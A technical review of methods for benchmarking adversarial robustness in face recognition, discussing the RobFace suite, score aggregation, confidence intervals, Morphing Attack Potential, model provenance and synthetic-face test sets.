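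That defence estimates which components of an image carry adversarial noise and removes them before recognition. It worked well on TALFW, while adversarial training brought a negligible improvement. But TALFW's images are fixed and their noise was computed without accounting for this defence, whereas an attacker can adapt the noise to it.

TALFW also can't show how a model would fare against an attack aimed at it. Zhang and Sun tried to solve this problem with RobFace, which they call the first robustness test suite that doesn't depend on the system under test. TALFW already used one set of images for every system, but RobFace adds a way of choosing the images so that scores on them follow the results of white-box attacks.

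### How RobFace chooses its images

Zhang and Sun used nine face recognition systems, numbered I to IX, which differ in backbone and mostly in loss. They built a separate set of images for each of eight alterations: noise within an ℓ2 budget, noise within an ℓ∞ budget, glasses, face masks, lighting, radial distortion (the bending caused by a camera lens), age and pose. The procedure for each alteration has four steps.

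1. **Source photographs.** They drew 6,000 pairs at random from LFW, CFP-FP and AgeDB-30.
2. **Candidates.** They attacked each pair for 100 gradient steps on System II, an ArcFace model. Whenever a step changed the similarity more than every earlier step had, they kept the image. The candidates therefore range from nearly harmless to strongly misleading.
3. **Reference scores.** They picked five of the nine systems at random for tuning and attacked each one with PGD. A system's reference score r is the share of pairs it still gets right.
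4. **Selection.** A genetic algorithm searched for a small subset of the candidates on which the five systems' scores follow their reference scores. It starts from random subsets, then repeatedly combines and alters the best ones, here for 1,000 rounds.

A system's RobFace score, r̃, is the share of the chosen images on which it makes the right decision. The images are chosen to bring the Pearson correlation between r̃ and r as close as possible to 1, which would mean that the two sets of scores lie on a rising straight line.

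Correlation alone isn't enough to find a good subset, because a subset could rank the five systems perfectly while their scores differed by only a fraction of a point. Zhang and Sun therefore added two regularisation terms, one favouring images that mislead many systems and the other favouring subsets that spread the systems' scores apart. The printed formula has the wrong sign for the first term and would favour weak images, so anyone rebuilding the suite should check the released code.

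Each finished set contains between 1,251 and 3,360 images. The glasses set has 2,334 images in which the frames cover at most 5% of the picture.

### How well the scores follow PGD

Across all nine systems, the correlation between RobFace and PGD was 0.99 for masks, age, pose and lighting, 0.97 for ℓ2 noise and radial distortion, 0.92 for ℓ∞ noise and 0.90 for glasses. These correlations reflect the order and relative spacing of the systems, not the level of their scores, so a RobFace score of 70% doesn't mean that a system would withstand PGD on 70% of pairs. If three systems kept 10%, 20% and 30% of their decisions under PGD and scored 60%, 65% and 70% on RobFace, the correlation would be exactly 1. The results for lighting were similar, with a correlation of 0.99 but clearly different scores on the two tests.

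Nine systems is also a very small sample. A correlation of 0.90 measured on nine systems has a 95% interval of about 0.59 to 0.98, and a correlation of 0.99 has one of about 0.95 to 0.998. These intervals are too favourable, because they assume nobody chose the images to fit any of the nine systems. The genetic algorithm had more than 100,000 yes-or-no choices to match five numbers for each alteration, so close agreement on the tuning systems was to be expected.

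The real evidence comes from the systems not used in the selection, on which Zhang and Sun report an average correlation of 0.95. They write that there were three such systems, but the selection used five of the nine, which leaves four. With four systems, the 95% interval for a correlation of 0.95 runs from −0.13 to almost 1, and a test that ranked them at random would get the order right one time in 24. The high correlations on all eight alterations make pure luck unlikely, but they come from the same nine systems, so they aren't eight independent confirmations.

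Zhang and Sun also rebuilt the glasses set with parts of the method removed.

| Version of the glasses set | All nine systems | Tuning systems | Held-out systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.90 | – | 0.99 |
| Without regularisation | 0.54 | 1.00 | −0.83 |
| Random glasses in place of the generated candidates | 0.19 | – | – |

Without regularisation, the selection matched the tuning systems perfectly but ranked the held-out ones nearly backwards. The result therefore depends heavily on the two added terms and their weights. If Zhang and Sun adjusted those weights after seeing how the held-out systems scored, the 0.99 would not come from a test on unseen systems. A high correlation within the held-out group also isn't sufficient, as the full method's two correlations show, because those systems can be in the right order among themselves but misplaced relative to the others. Zhang and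 Sun therefore emphasise the overall figure.

The candidate images were computed on System II, so they are a white-box attack on that system and transfer attacks on the other eight. Leaving System II out of the correlations would make the test cleaner.

A stronger check could reuse the same nine systems. There are 126 ways to choose five of them for tuning, and repeating the test with a few dozen of these selections would show how often the held-out correlation is high and how often it drops sharply. The selections would overlap, so the results still couldn't replace a test on newer systems with unfamiliar architectures.

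Agreeing with PGD also isn't the same as measuring robustness. Zhang and Sun included a second reference, CLEVER, which estimates how fast a model's output can change near an image. The correlations involving CLEVER were only 0.48 and 0.63 for the two kinds of bounded noise.

### Computing time

RobFace took an average of 14 to 167 seconds per alteration, depending on the system, while PGD took between 19 minutes and almost four hours. The speedup ranged from 50 times for System IX to more than 400 times for System I, with an average near the 200 times that Zhang and Sun give.

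This leaves out the time needed to build the suite. For each alteration, generating the candidates took about 460 minutes and selecting from them about 120, and PGD attacks on the five tuning systems took about 96 minutes per system. At these rates, the time saved in testing makes up for the time spent building a set after about eleven systems. Somebody who downloads the finished suite saves time from the first test, as does a developer who checks every new version of one model.

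### Training on the test

Developers can train on a public set of images. Zhang and Sun tried this with System V, which originally got none of the glasses images right. After fine-tuning on the public suite, it scored 98%. They then reran the selection with a different random seed, and the system scored 52% on the new images.

They attribute the remaining improvement to adversarial training, saying the system became more robust by learning from attacked images. This is probably part of the explanation, but the second selection drew on the same candidates as the first, which came from the same 6,000 pairs and the same attack on System II. If both selections had been random, about a third of the new images would share their source pair with an image in the old set. Even if System V got 98% of those right, it would need about 30% on the rest to reach 52%, so it had learned something that worked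 on other faces. What it learned may still apply only to glasses generated in this way. Attacking the fine-tuned system with PGD would show how much of the 52% reflects real robustness.

Testing with the new seed exposed the cheating, but System V still benefited from it. A buyer who saw only the second score would rank System V above a system that scored 40% without cheating.

### Secret and renewed test sets

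Keeping the images secret, or replacing them regularly, stops developers from memorising particular pictures. Zhang and Sun point out that combining different seeds for the eight alterations gives a huge number of possible suites. Ten versions of each alteration would give 10⁸, or 100 million, suites. But all of them would draw on the same eight pools of candidates, so a developer who trained a model on those pools would be prepared for every suite.

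Developers can also generate their own candidate images with the published method. This is ordinary adversarial training, and it is a problem only if the system improves against this method and nothing else. Renewing the set with new source photographs and a different model for computing the attacks would make it much harder to prepare for than changing only the seed. The same problem can arise with ordinary image damage. Kang and colleagues suggest training on OODFace's corruptions to make models more robust. This may well work, but a model's score on those corruptions would then be a poor measure of how it handles kinds of damage it hasn't seen.

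Secrecy also becomes less effective with each submission, because every score the tester returns gives the developer some information. With 2,334 images and a true score near 50%, chance moves a result by about one percentage point. A developer who submits 20 equally good versions and publishes the best result would gain about two points from luck. Limiting submissions keeps this effect small.

Renewing the set makes scores from different dates harder to compare, since the new set may be easier than the old one. The tester can run a few older models on both sets to measure the difference, or retest all the competing models on the new one.

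Neither measure helps with images that have become outdated. RobFace's candidates were computed on one ArcFace model with a residual backbone. A future system might score well only because it differs from that model, so testing its robustness still requires attacking the system itself.

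## Combining results into one score or ranking

RobFR reports 14 white-box medians for each undefended model, one for each combination of attack, norm and goal. Choosing a model requires combining these medians, and different ways of combining them put different models first.

### The question each summary answers

| Summary | Question |
|---|---|
| Median minimum perturbation | How large a change reverses half of the decisions? |
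| Mean minimum perturbation | How large a change does an attacker need on average, counting very easy and very hard pairs? |
| Low percentile, such as the 10th | How small a change is enough on the easiest pairs? |
| Average over attacks | How does the model fare against an attack picked at random from the list? |
| Strongest attack | How does it fare against the best attack tried? |
| Success rate at one budget | How often does an attacker with this limit succeed? |
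| Curve over all budgets | How does the answer depend on the limit? |
| Absolute loss of accuracy | How many more mistakes occur per 100 comparisons? |
| Relative loss of accuracy | What share of the original accuracy disappears? |

The median describes a typical pair, but some attackers can choose their victim. If an attacker has ten potential victims and the resulting pairs are independent, there is a 65% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) that at least one pair is among the easiest tenth. The 10th percentile is a better guide to that risk than the median.

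A mean stays finite only if the tester caps each pair's minimum at some limit B. If εᵢ is the minimum for pair i and S(ε) the success rate at budget ε, then

(1/N) · Σ min(εᵢ, B) = ∫₀ᴮ (1 − S(ε)) dε

so the limited mean equals the area above the success curve up to B. The choice of B can decide the order. In the earlier example of two models tested on five pairs, model A's minima ran from 0.9 to 1.2, while model B's were 0.2, 0.3, 1.1, 2.5 and 3.0. With a limit of 1, A leads by 0.98 to 0.70. With a limit of 2, B leads by 1.12 to 1.04.

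Averaging over attacks can also change the leader. These are two models' ℓ2 medians for dodging in RobFR:

| Model | FGSM | BIM | MIM | C&W | Average | Smallest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 1.53 | 0.86 | 0.97 | 0.79 | 1.04 | 0.79 |
| CosFace-IR | 1.33 | 0.91 | 0.98 | 0.85 | 1.02 | 0.85 |

ResNet50 has the highest average of all 15 models only because the single-step FGSM works badly on it. An attacker would use another method, so the smallest median across attacks is the better measure of security. Adding a weak attack to a benchmark raises every model's average without making any model safer. *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models* (2026) describes a score from 0 to 100 for tabular models, computed both as an average over attacks and for the worst case.

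The worst case is even stricter when the tester picks the strongest attack for each pair instead of one attack for all pairs. Suppose one attack needs changes of 0.4, 1.0 and 1.6 on three pairs, and another needs 1.6, 1.0 and 0.4. Both medians are 1.0, but an attacker who can try both needs only 0.4, 1.0 and 0.4, a median of 0.4. RobustBench, a leaderboard for image classifiers, uses AutoAttack, a combination of four attacks, according to *VanillaBench* (2026).

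Combined results can also show whether a single attack was strong enough. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) merges the curves of several attacks into one worst-case curve, then scores each attack by the area between its curve and the merged one. A score of 1 means the attack did as well as the whole group at every budget.

The ranking of two models by loss of accuracy can depend on whether the loss is measured in percentage points or as a share of the original accuracy. Suppose an attack lowers one model's accuracy from 98% to 88% and another's from 80% to 71%. The first model loses more points (10 against 9), but the second loses a larger share of its accuracy (11.3% against 10.2%). Neither measure shows that the first model is still far more accurate under attack.

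Scores that combine robustness with other properties depend on how widely models vary on each property. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) measured the robustness of image classifiers in two ways. Switching from the first measure to the second, AutoAttack, reduced the standard deviation of robustness across models from 0.11 to 0.03, so a lead of 0.1 grew from about 0.9 standard deviations to 3.3. Robustness then dominated the combined score, and only adversarially robust models reached the top five. The overall ranking changed substantially even though the two robustness measures had a rank correlation of 0.64. A combined ranking of ordinary and adversarially trained face models could have the same problem.

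### Five models under two rules

Among RobFR's 15 undefended models, CosFace-IR has the highest C&W median for dodging but ties for sixth on impersonation. Softmax-IR is first on impersonation and fifth on dodging, while FaceNet is fifth on impersonation and last on dodging. The table ranks these three models and two others by the mean of their results on the two goals and by the worse of the two results.

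| Model | Dodging | Impersonation | Mean | Rank | Worse goal | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax-IR | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.745 | 1 | 0.71 | 1 |
| CosFace-IR | 0.85 | 0.55 | 0.700 | 2 | 0.55 | 3 |
| SphereFace-IR | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.665 | 3 | 0.63 | 2 |
| AM-IR | 0.74 | 0.49 | 0.615 | 4 | 0.49 | 5 |
| FaceNet | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.575 | 5 | 0.54 | 4 |

Two pairs of adjacent models swap places when models are ranked by their worse result instead of the mean of their dodging and impersonation results. CosFace-IR and AM-IR both resist dodging much better than impersonation, and the mean lets their strength against dodging offset their weakness against impersonation. Ranking by the worse result suits a system that has to withstand both kinds of attack. Both rules treat a change of a given size as equally serious for dodging and impersonation, and part of the gap between a model's two results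 comes from its threshold.

A system usually faces one attacker more than the other, so a weighted mean may fit better:

score = w · dodging + (1 − w) · impersonation

Softmax-IR scores highest of the 15 models until w reaches about 0.70, and CosFace-IR scores highest above that. An operator worried almost entirely about people evading surveillance would therefore choose CosFace-IR, while one worried about impostors would choose Softmax-IR.

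Some models can be compared without choosing weights. Softmax-IR has higher medians than ten of the other models on both dodging and impersonation, so it beats them under any weighting. ResNet50 ties with ArcFace on dodging and does worse on impersonation. Only the choice among the remaining four candidates (Softmax-IR, ArcFace, ArcFace-IR and CosFace-IR) depends on the weights.

Another common rule is the mean win rate, the share of head-to-head comparisons that a model wins. With a tie counted as half a win, ArcFace comes first on the C&W medians with 24.5 wins out of 28, ahead of Softmax-IR and ArcFace-IR with 24 each. ArcFace beats Softmax-IR by only 0.01 on dodging and loses to it by 0.07 on impersonation, but a win rate doesn't reflect the size of a lead. The win rate also depends on which models are in the pool. Without ResNet50, ArcFace and Softmax-IR would tie at 23 wins out of 26.

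*How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) found that the mean win rate, which ignores the size of a lead, makes a leaderboard harder to manipulate because a developer has to improve on a broader set of comparisons. A model already near the top can still gain places with a few well-chosen improvements.

### How certain is a success rate?

Suppose an attack succeeds on 600 of 3,000 pairs, or 20%. The Wilson interval, a standard confidence interval for a proportion p measured on N independent pairs, is

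[ p + z²/(2N) ± z·√( p(1 − p)/N + z²/(4N²) ) ] / (1 + z²/N)

with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence. For p = 0.2 and N = 3,000, it runs from 18.6% to 21.5%.

This is too narrow if the same people or photographs appear in several pairs. A person whose embedding lies close to many strangers' embeddings may be easy to impersonate in every pair they belong to, so ten pairs with this person provide less information than ten pairs with different people. Fogliato, Patil and Perona (2023), in *Confidence Intervals for Error Rates in 1:1 Matching Tasks*, replace N with an effective sample size:

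N* = p(1 − p) / Var(p)

where Var(p) is the variance of the measured rate, including the effect of shared people. If the 3,000 pairs were worth only 1,000 independent ones, the interval would widen to 17.6% to 22.6%.

For different-person pairs, Fogliato and colleagues calculate this variance for a test that compares all G people with each other:

Var(p) = [ 2·V + 4(G − 2)·C ] / [ G(G − 1) ]

V is the variance of the result for one pair of people, and C is the covariance between two pairs that share a person. Suppose there are 50 people with one photograph each, a success rate of 10%, and a correlation of 0.05 between pairs that share a person. The 1,225 comparisons then give about as much precision as 211 independent ones. LFW's standard pairs overlap much less. The problem is more serious in tests with only a few impersonation targets. In Adv-TGD's design, each target appears in 200 of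 the 1,000 pairs, and a correlation of 0.05 between pairs with the same target would reduce the effective sample to about 91.

Resampling gives a confidence interval without a formula, but the tester has to resample people rather than pairs. For dodging, the tester draws people at random with replacement, takes all the same-person pairs of everyone drawn, and recomputes the success rate. After 1,000 rounds, the middle 95% of the results form the interval.

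This simple version makes the interval too narrow for impersonation pairs, because each pair involves two people. Fogliato and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval with N* or, when the rate isn't close to zero, a "double-or-nothing" bootstrap. In each round of the bootstrap, a separate coin flip gives each person a weight of 0 or 2, and each pair's weight is the product of its two people's weights. The rate is then the weighted share of successes. In one simulation with 50 people and five images each, two algorithms had the same true false accept rate, but intervals that ignored the overlap between pairs made one look worse. These methods were developed for ordinary errors, but they should also work for dodging and impersonation successes, which are also wrong decisions on pairs.

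Comparing two models requires an interval for the difference between their attack success rates. Suppose attacks succeed on 600 pairs for model A and 660 for model B. The separate intervals, 18.6% to 21.5% and 20.6% to 23.5%, overlap. But if 530 of the successes are on the same pairs, the models differ on only 200 pairs, with attacks succeeding against only A on 70 and only B on 130. The difference of 2 percentage points then has an interval of about 1.1 to 2.9, which excludes zero. If the tester computes the interval by resampling, each round uses the same draw of people for both models, and this procedure also works for medians.

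Scores vary between training runs, and adding test pairs doesn't reduce that variation. If a training recipe's scores have a standard deviation of 0.05 across runs, the 95% interval for their mean is about ±0.12 with three runs and ±0.06 with five. RobFR gives one value per model, without intervals or repeated runs, so the gap of 0.035 between the mean scores of CosFace-IR and SphereFace-IR is weak evidence about their losses. Someone choosing between two published model files doesn't need the extra runs.

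A ranking should include ties when the scores are uncertain. Two models can share a place if the interval for the difference between their scores includes zero. The tester can also rank the models in every resampling round and report the range of places each model holds in 95% of the rounds, such as "second to fifth".

### Morphing Attack Potential

All the rules so far summarise each model separately. Morphing Attack Potential (MAP) instead counts how many models the same altered image misleads. It was designed for morphs, which blend two people's faces into one photograph. If a passport office accepts a morph, both people may be able to use the passport. *Morphing Attack Potential* (Ferrara, Maltoni and colleagues, 2022) proposed the measure, and the international standard ISO/IEC 20059, *Methodologies to evaluate the resistance of biometric systems to morphing attacks* (2025), adopted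 it.

MAP is a table in which

MAP[r, c] = share of morphs that match both people in at least r attempts each on at least c systems

An attempt is one comparison of the morph with a new photograph of a person, such as one taken at a border gate. Under Ferrara and colleagues' formula, the c systems on which the morph matches can differ between the two people, so a morph that matches one person only on system X and the other only on system Y counts for c = 1.

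For a simpler example, suppose each altered image has to match only one person. Two attacks produce four images each, and the tester tries every image twice on each of three systems, for 24 attempts per attack.

- Attack P produces two images that succeed in every attempt and two that always fail.
- Attack Q produces four images, each of which succeeds twice on one system, once on another and never on the third.

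Both attacks succeed in 12 of 24 attempts, so both have an average success rate of 50%. Their MAP tables are very different:

| Successful attempts | P, 1+ systems | P, 2+ systems | P, all 3 | Q, 1+ systems | Q, 2+ systems | Q, all 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Both | 50% | 50% | 50% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

Attack Q is more useful to an attacker who can find out which system will accept the image, while Attack P is better for one who doesn't know which system they will face, because half of its images work on every system. In this one-person version, the average of the six cells always equals the average success rate, so averaging them loses the extra information in the table.

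The standard also defines a weighted average. *Arc2Morph* (Di Domenico, Franco and colleagues, 2026) gives the weights for its summary curves as r divided by the number of rows and c divided by the number of columns, so images that work repeatedly on many systems count most. If the single score multiplies the two weights, P scores 50% and Q about 28%.

The rankings of real attacks change in the same way. Di Domenico and colleagues tested morphs of synthetic faces on three commercial systems, with one attempt per person and thresholds set for a FAR of 0.1%. Their own method, Arc2Morph, generates a face from a blend of two identities, while the older C02 method warps and blends the photographs.

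| Method | At least 1 system | At least 2 systems | All 3 systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arc2Morph | 97.6% | 86.5% | 63.6% |
| C02 | 94.1% | 86.7% | 74.0% |

Ferrara and colleagues had found a similar reversal between C02 and another method, C05, on four open models. Counting images with at least one successful attempt, C02 led 51.6% to 38.2% when success on any one model was enough, but trailed 0.9% to 1.9% when success on all four was required. The second comparison is much less certain because it rests on about six of 700 images for C02 and 26 of 1,359 for C05. Three of the four models rejected between 27% and 32% of genuine attempts, which lowered the MAP values for both methods. Ferrara and colleagues advise using systems of similar accuracy.

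MAP can't rank the models because each column gives a number of systems without identifying them, so a benchmark still needs a success rate for each model. Tables with different numbers of systems aren't comparable, since adding a system can only raise the "at least one" column and lower the "all" column. Including closely related models in the pool also makes an attack look more general than it is.

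Ferrara and colleagues suggest using MAP for other attacks, such as deepfakes and makeup. It would suit transfer attacks and fixed test sets, where every model receives the same altered image, but not white-box comparisons, where the attacker computes a new image for each model.

### A reporting template

The template below, filled in for CosFace-IR in RobFR, reports the two goals separately and shows what a combined score leaves out. A combined score can follow the table, along with the rule used to calculate it. Here, the mean of the two C&W medians is 0.70 (fourth of 15), and the worse median is 0.55 (tied for fifth).

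| Result | Dodging | Impersonation |
|---|---|---|
| Test pairs | 3,000 same-person | 3,000 different-person |
| Wrong before the attack | Not separate (0.3% overall) | Not separate (0.3% overall) |
| Median change, strongest ℓ2 attack (C&W) | 0.85 | 0.55 |
| Median change, other ℓ2 attacks (FGSM, BIM, MIM) | 1.33, 0.91, 0.98 | 0.69, 0.56, 0.59 |
| 95% interval, resampled by person | Missing | Missing |
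| Success rate at each budget | Curve | Curve |
| Success of attacks computed on other models | One rate per surrogate | One rate per surrogate |
| Spread over training runs | Missing | Missing |
| Rank among 15 by C&W median, with ties | 1st | 6th to 7th |

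## What shared model repositories can and cannot support

Every ranking above depends on which models someone had published. The main benefit of a shared repository is that everyone tests the same weights, so any difference between two laboratories' results must come from how they ran the test. If each laboratory trained its own CosFace model, the models themselves would also differ.

Accuracy measurements on shared models can be closely repeatable, as RobFR's 15 undefended models show. Four years after RobFR appeared, the paper that introduced the damaged photographs described earlier retested all 15 on clean LFW pairs. Ten accuracies matched the original figures to one decimal place, and the other five differed by 0.1 or 0.2 percentage points, or roughly 6 to 12 of the 6,000 pairs.

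Downloading models also saves a lot of computing. Wang and colleagues used four graphics cards to train the 19 models in FaceX-Zoo's two series. They list 20 results because MobileFaceNet trained with MV-Softmax belongs to both series. They released the training logs along with the code and weights, so users can check how training went.

Two people can confirm that they have the same file by comparing checksums, which are short codes computed from a file's contents that in practice change if any byte changes. The UniFace collection on Hugging Face has 62 files, and its software checks each one against a SHA256 checksum after downloading it. File names are much less reliable. Five of the files' original names, including "resnet18.onnx", occur in two source repositories, and the collection's copies have new names.

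### Fifteen models are not fifteen independent samples

Related models tend to give similar results, so they add less evidence for general claims, such as "lightweight networks are easier to attack", than their number suggests. This doesn't matter to someone who only wants to choose between the published files.

A formula from survey sampling shows how much less. Suppose N models fall into groups of sizes m₁, m₂ and so on, and the results of two models in the same group have a correlation of ρ, while models in different groups are unrelated. The average over the pool is then as precise as the average over

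N_eff = N² / ( N + ρ · Σ mᵢ(mᵢ − 1) )

independent models. The table uses ρ = 0.5, an invented value, and groups each pool in two ways.

| Pool | Grouped by | Largest group | N_eff |
|---|---|---|---|
| RobFR, 15 undefended models | Backbone | 5 with IResNet50 | 8.7 |
| RobFR, 15 undefended models | Loss formula | 9 with the CosFace formula | 4.2 |
| FaceX-Zoo, 19 models | Backbone | 8 with MobileFaceNet | 7.7 |
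| FaceX-Zoo, 19 models | Training data | all 19 | 1.9 |

The nine models in the second row include AM-IR, whose loss has the same formula as CosFace. The last row shows the limits of a controlled series such as FaceX-Zoo, whose 19 models share one training set. They are good for comparing backbones, but if the training set strongly affects robustness, they provide little more evidence about face recognition models in general than two unrelated models would.

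A simple check is to leave out one model family at a time and recompute the result. If a correlation across RobFR's pool disappears without the five IResNet50 models, it reflects the difference between that family and the rest.

Families of related models can be hard to identify because developers rename, convert and fine-tune each other's checkpoints. Converting a file to another format changes its checksum but hardly changes the embeddings. Fine-tuning changes them more, though they may still resemble those of the parent model. To check whether two models are related, a tester can pass 100 photographs through both and compute the cosine between the two embeddings of each photograph. Nothing makes the 512 numbers in each embedding mean the same thing across separate training runs, so the cosines for unrelated models should mostly lie near zero, with a typical size of about 1/√512, or 0.04.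 An average of 0.7 would be strong evidence of a common ancestor. The test does not detect shared training data or a descendant whose developer retrained the final layer from scratch.

Shared mistakes can also suggest that two models have a common source. CosFace-IR and ArcFace-IR each get about 18 of LFW's 6,000 pairs wrong. If their mistakes were independent, the expected number in common would be 18 × 18 / 6,000, or about 0.05, so even three or four shared errors would be far more than expected by chance. But some shared errors come from wrong labels, which count against every model, and others from pairs that are hard for any model. The tester should therefore remove the known label errors and compare the remaining overlap with that of models from clearly different sources.

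### Do RobFace's nine systems come from FaceX-Zoo?

Zhang and Sun tuned RobFace's images on five face recognition systems and checked them on the other four. That check is less informative if all nine systems have closely related origins. They list each system's architecture and loss function but don't name the source of the weights in the paper or on their project page.

Seven of the nine systems use a backbone from FaceX-Zoo, which suggests that they came from that toolkit. The losses fit less well. FaceX-Zoo's published experiments pair every backbone except MobileFaceNet with only one loss, MV-Softmax, and four of the seven systems use a combination that doesn't appear there. At most three systems can therefore be models from those experiments. The four with other combinations may still come from the same code, because users can combine any backbone and loss by editing a configuration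 file.

If Zhang and Sun trained the systems with FaceX-Zoo's code and its standard dataset, the high correlation on held-out systems would apply to new models from the same toolkit, but there would be less reason to expect it for other models. Comparing the systems' embeddings with those produced by the published FaceX-Zoo weights could show where the three possible matches came from. RobFR's checkpoints would make a better held-out set because another group trained or collected them.

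### Where the training photographs came from

Most public checkpoints trace back to a few collections of photographs taken from the web without asking the people in them.

| Dataset | Source of the photographs | Role in the benchmarks above | Availability |
|---|---|---|---|
| CASIA-WebFace | Actors' pages on the film site IMDb | Trained the public SphereFace model and RobFR's PGD-AT and TRADES models | Published in 2014, and now passed around in repackaged copies |
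| MS-Celeb-1M | Web searches for celebrities | Trained FaceX-Zoo's models and, as MS1MV2, Deng and colleagues' ArcFace | Microsoft withdrew it in 2019 |
| MegaFace | Photographs on Flickr | Test set for ArcFace, RobFR and FaceX-Zoo | The University of Washington no longer distributes it |

CASIA-WebFace is small, with about half a million photographs of 10,000 people, according to *WebFace260M* (2021). MS-Celeb-1M had around ten million photographs of 100,000 people, but roughly half of the labels were wrong, which is why so many groups made cleaned versions, such as MS1MV2, MS1MV3 and MS-Celeb-1M-v1c. Two models "trained on MS-Celeb-1M" may therefore have learned from different but largely overlapping sets of photographs.

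Copies of the dataset and models trained on them remained in use after Microsoft withdrew it, but the models became harder to study. Anyone who wants to retrain a checkpoint, or find out whether a particular person was in its training data, now depends on an unofficial copy that may not match the original. MegaFace causes a similar problem for testing, because a laboratory without the photographs can't reproduce the MegaFace results in older papers. Even when the dataset was available, its official test came as a compiled program, which Wang and colleagues found so inconvenient that they wrote their own version.

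Licences are another difficulty because a repository can have one for its code and another for its weights, and neither establishes what the photographers or the people in the photographs allowed. The UniFace collection lists licence terms for each file, and some of its weights come from repositories with the permissive MIT licence although their developers trained them on MS1MV2. That licence covers only what the developers had the right to give away, which may not include the photographs. InsightFace releases its code under the MIT licence but restricts its trained models to non-commercial research. A university can therefore attack these models for a paper, but a company would need permission to do so when choosing a product. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation and the Biometric Information Privacy Act in Illinois also regulate the handling of biometric data.

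### People who appear in both training and test

LFW consists of news photographs, so many of the people in it are celebrities, as are the people in CASIA-WebFace and MS-Celeb-1M. Some people in LFW are therefore almost certainly also in these training sets, unless the developer removed them. Training pulls each person's embeddings together and pushes other people's away, so images of people in the training data probably start farther from the threshold than images of other people. The model then looks more robust on the test than it would on people outside its training data.

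Comparing names finds the obvious overlaps between training and test sets but misses people whose names are spelled differently or who are mislabeled. Searching by embedding finds more, but it also produces many false matches. Comparing one photograph of each of LFW's 5,749 people with one of each of the 85,000 people in MS1MV2 takes 489 million comparisons, so a FAR of one in a million would give about 489 false matches. After somebody has looked at the candidates, the tester can report results separately for pairs with and without a person from the training set, which shows whether the overlap affected the scores.

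Published descriptions of test sets also need checking. In the dataset sizes quoted in the first section, Deng and colleagues give 5,749 people for both CALFW and CPLFW, the same number as for LFW. Wang and colleagues give 4,025 for CALFW and 3,930 for CPLFW. For AgeDB-30, Deng and colleagues give 16,488 photographs of 568 people, while Wang and colleagues give 12,240 photographs of 440 people. The smaller figures may describe only the photographs in the standard test pairs. Anyone who resamples by person to get a confidence interval should count the people in the pair list.

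### Testing on faces of people who don't exist

Generated faces might avoid many of these problems. In *Benchmarking Face Recognition without Real Faces* (2026), Borsukiewicz, Lunghi and colleagues at the University of Luxembourg tested whether generated faces could replace photographs in benchmarks. They compared 12 synthetic datasets with seven real ones by running 24 trained models on every set. The real datasets were LFW, CALFW, CPLFW, AgeDB-30, CFP-FP, and the large collections IJB-B and IJB-C, which include video frames.

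For each synthetic set, they drew 3,000 pairs of the same invented person and 3,000 pairs of different ones, as in LFW. They then measured agreement with the real sets in two ways. Spearman's rank correlation measures how closely the order of the models on the synthetic set matches their order on the real one. The mean absolute error is the average size of the difference between a model's error rates on the two sets.

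The MorphFace and Vec2Face datasets agreed best with the real sets. The table averages their results over all seven. The equal error rate is the error rate at the threshold where the false accept rate (FAR) equals the false reject rate. The other rows give the false reject rate at a fixed FAR.

| Measure | Rank correlation, MorphFace | Rank correlation, Vec2Face | Difference in error rate, MorphFace | Difference in error rate, Vec2Face |
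|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal error rate | 0.89 | 0.89 | 3.6 points | 3.6 points |
| False rejects at a FAR of 1% | 0.91 | 0.90 | 8.8 points | 9.6 points |
| False rejects at a FAR of 0.1% | 0.88 | 0.90 | 12.3 points | 11.0 points |
| False rejects with no false accepts | 0.79 | 0.77 | 23.8 points | 23.8 points |

An operator could use either set to draw up a shortlist, because the ranking of the models carries over well. The error rates do not carry over well, and a false reject rate that may be off by 12 points is too inaccurate for planning staffing at a border gate.

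Part of the difference in the last two rows comes from the number of pairs. With 3,000 different-person pairs, the three most similar determine the threshold for a FAR of 0.1%, and the most similar one determines it for no false accepts. The IJB tests have about eight million comparisons, so their most similar pair of strangers is likely to be much more alike, which forces a stricter threshold and more false rejects. Results on real sets of different sizes would differ for the same reason. In the last row, the difference from IJB-B is 55 points for MorphFace and 56 for Vec2Face, while the difference from the five real sets made of photograph pairs averages about 17 points for each.

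Accuracy differences of about three points are also normal between real tests. For example, Deng and colleagues' ArcFace model scored almost eight points lower on CPLFW than on LFW.

### Why a high correlation can mislead

The study also reports Pearson's correlation, which measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line. The weaker synthetic sets look better on this measure than on rank correlation. SynMulti-PIE has an average Pearson correlation of 0.85 with the real sets on the equal error rate, but its rank correlation is −0.10, so it orders the models slightly worse than chance.

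A few very poor models in the pool can produce this pattern. Suppose four models have error rates of 1%, 2%, 3% and 30% on real photographs, and 3%, 2%, 1% and 30% on synthetic ones. Pearson's correlation is 0.99 because the last model has by far the highest error rate on both sets. The rank correlation is only 0.2 because the order of the three good models is reversed on the synthetic set. A pool with a wide range of quality makes almost any benchmark look valid by Pearson's correlation, and so does a robustness pool that mixes adversarially trained models with ordinary ones.

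SynMulti-PIE and ControlFace10k, the two sets designed for evaluation, had the lowest rank correlations. ControlFace10k's average over the four measures was −0.52. It has three images each of 3,336 invented people, many of whom look too much alike. In SynMulti-PIE, some pairs of images of the same person differ so much that no reasonable model would match them, while other pairs are too easy.

Realistic images didn't guarantee a good benchmark either. Borsukiewicz and colleagues measured each synthetic set's distance from the real ones using the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the averages and spreads of features extracted from two sets of images, in this case by a face recognition network. Sets with a very high distance made poor benchmarks, but CemiFace was closer to the real photographs than either winner and still ranked the models less well, with an average rank correlation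 of 0.65 compared with 0.87 for the winners.

### The Luxembourg pool has relatives too

At least ten of the 24 models were trained on cleaned versions of MS-Celeb-1M. Seven others share a ResNet50 backbone and were trained only on synthetic faces, which in five cases came from generators in the comparison. Two of these five used faces from Vec2Face, so their training data may include some of the invented people who appear in the comparison. This probably doesn't explain Vec2Face's success, because MorphFace did equally well and no model in the pool was trained on its faces. Recomputing the correlations without the seven models would show whether it does.

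The study's confidence intervals come from 10,000 rounds of resampling. If each round drew models one at a time, as is usual, the intervals are too narrow because models in the same family are not independent. Drawing whole families would fix this, but the intervals would be wide because there are so few families.

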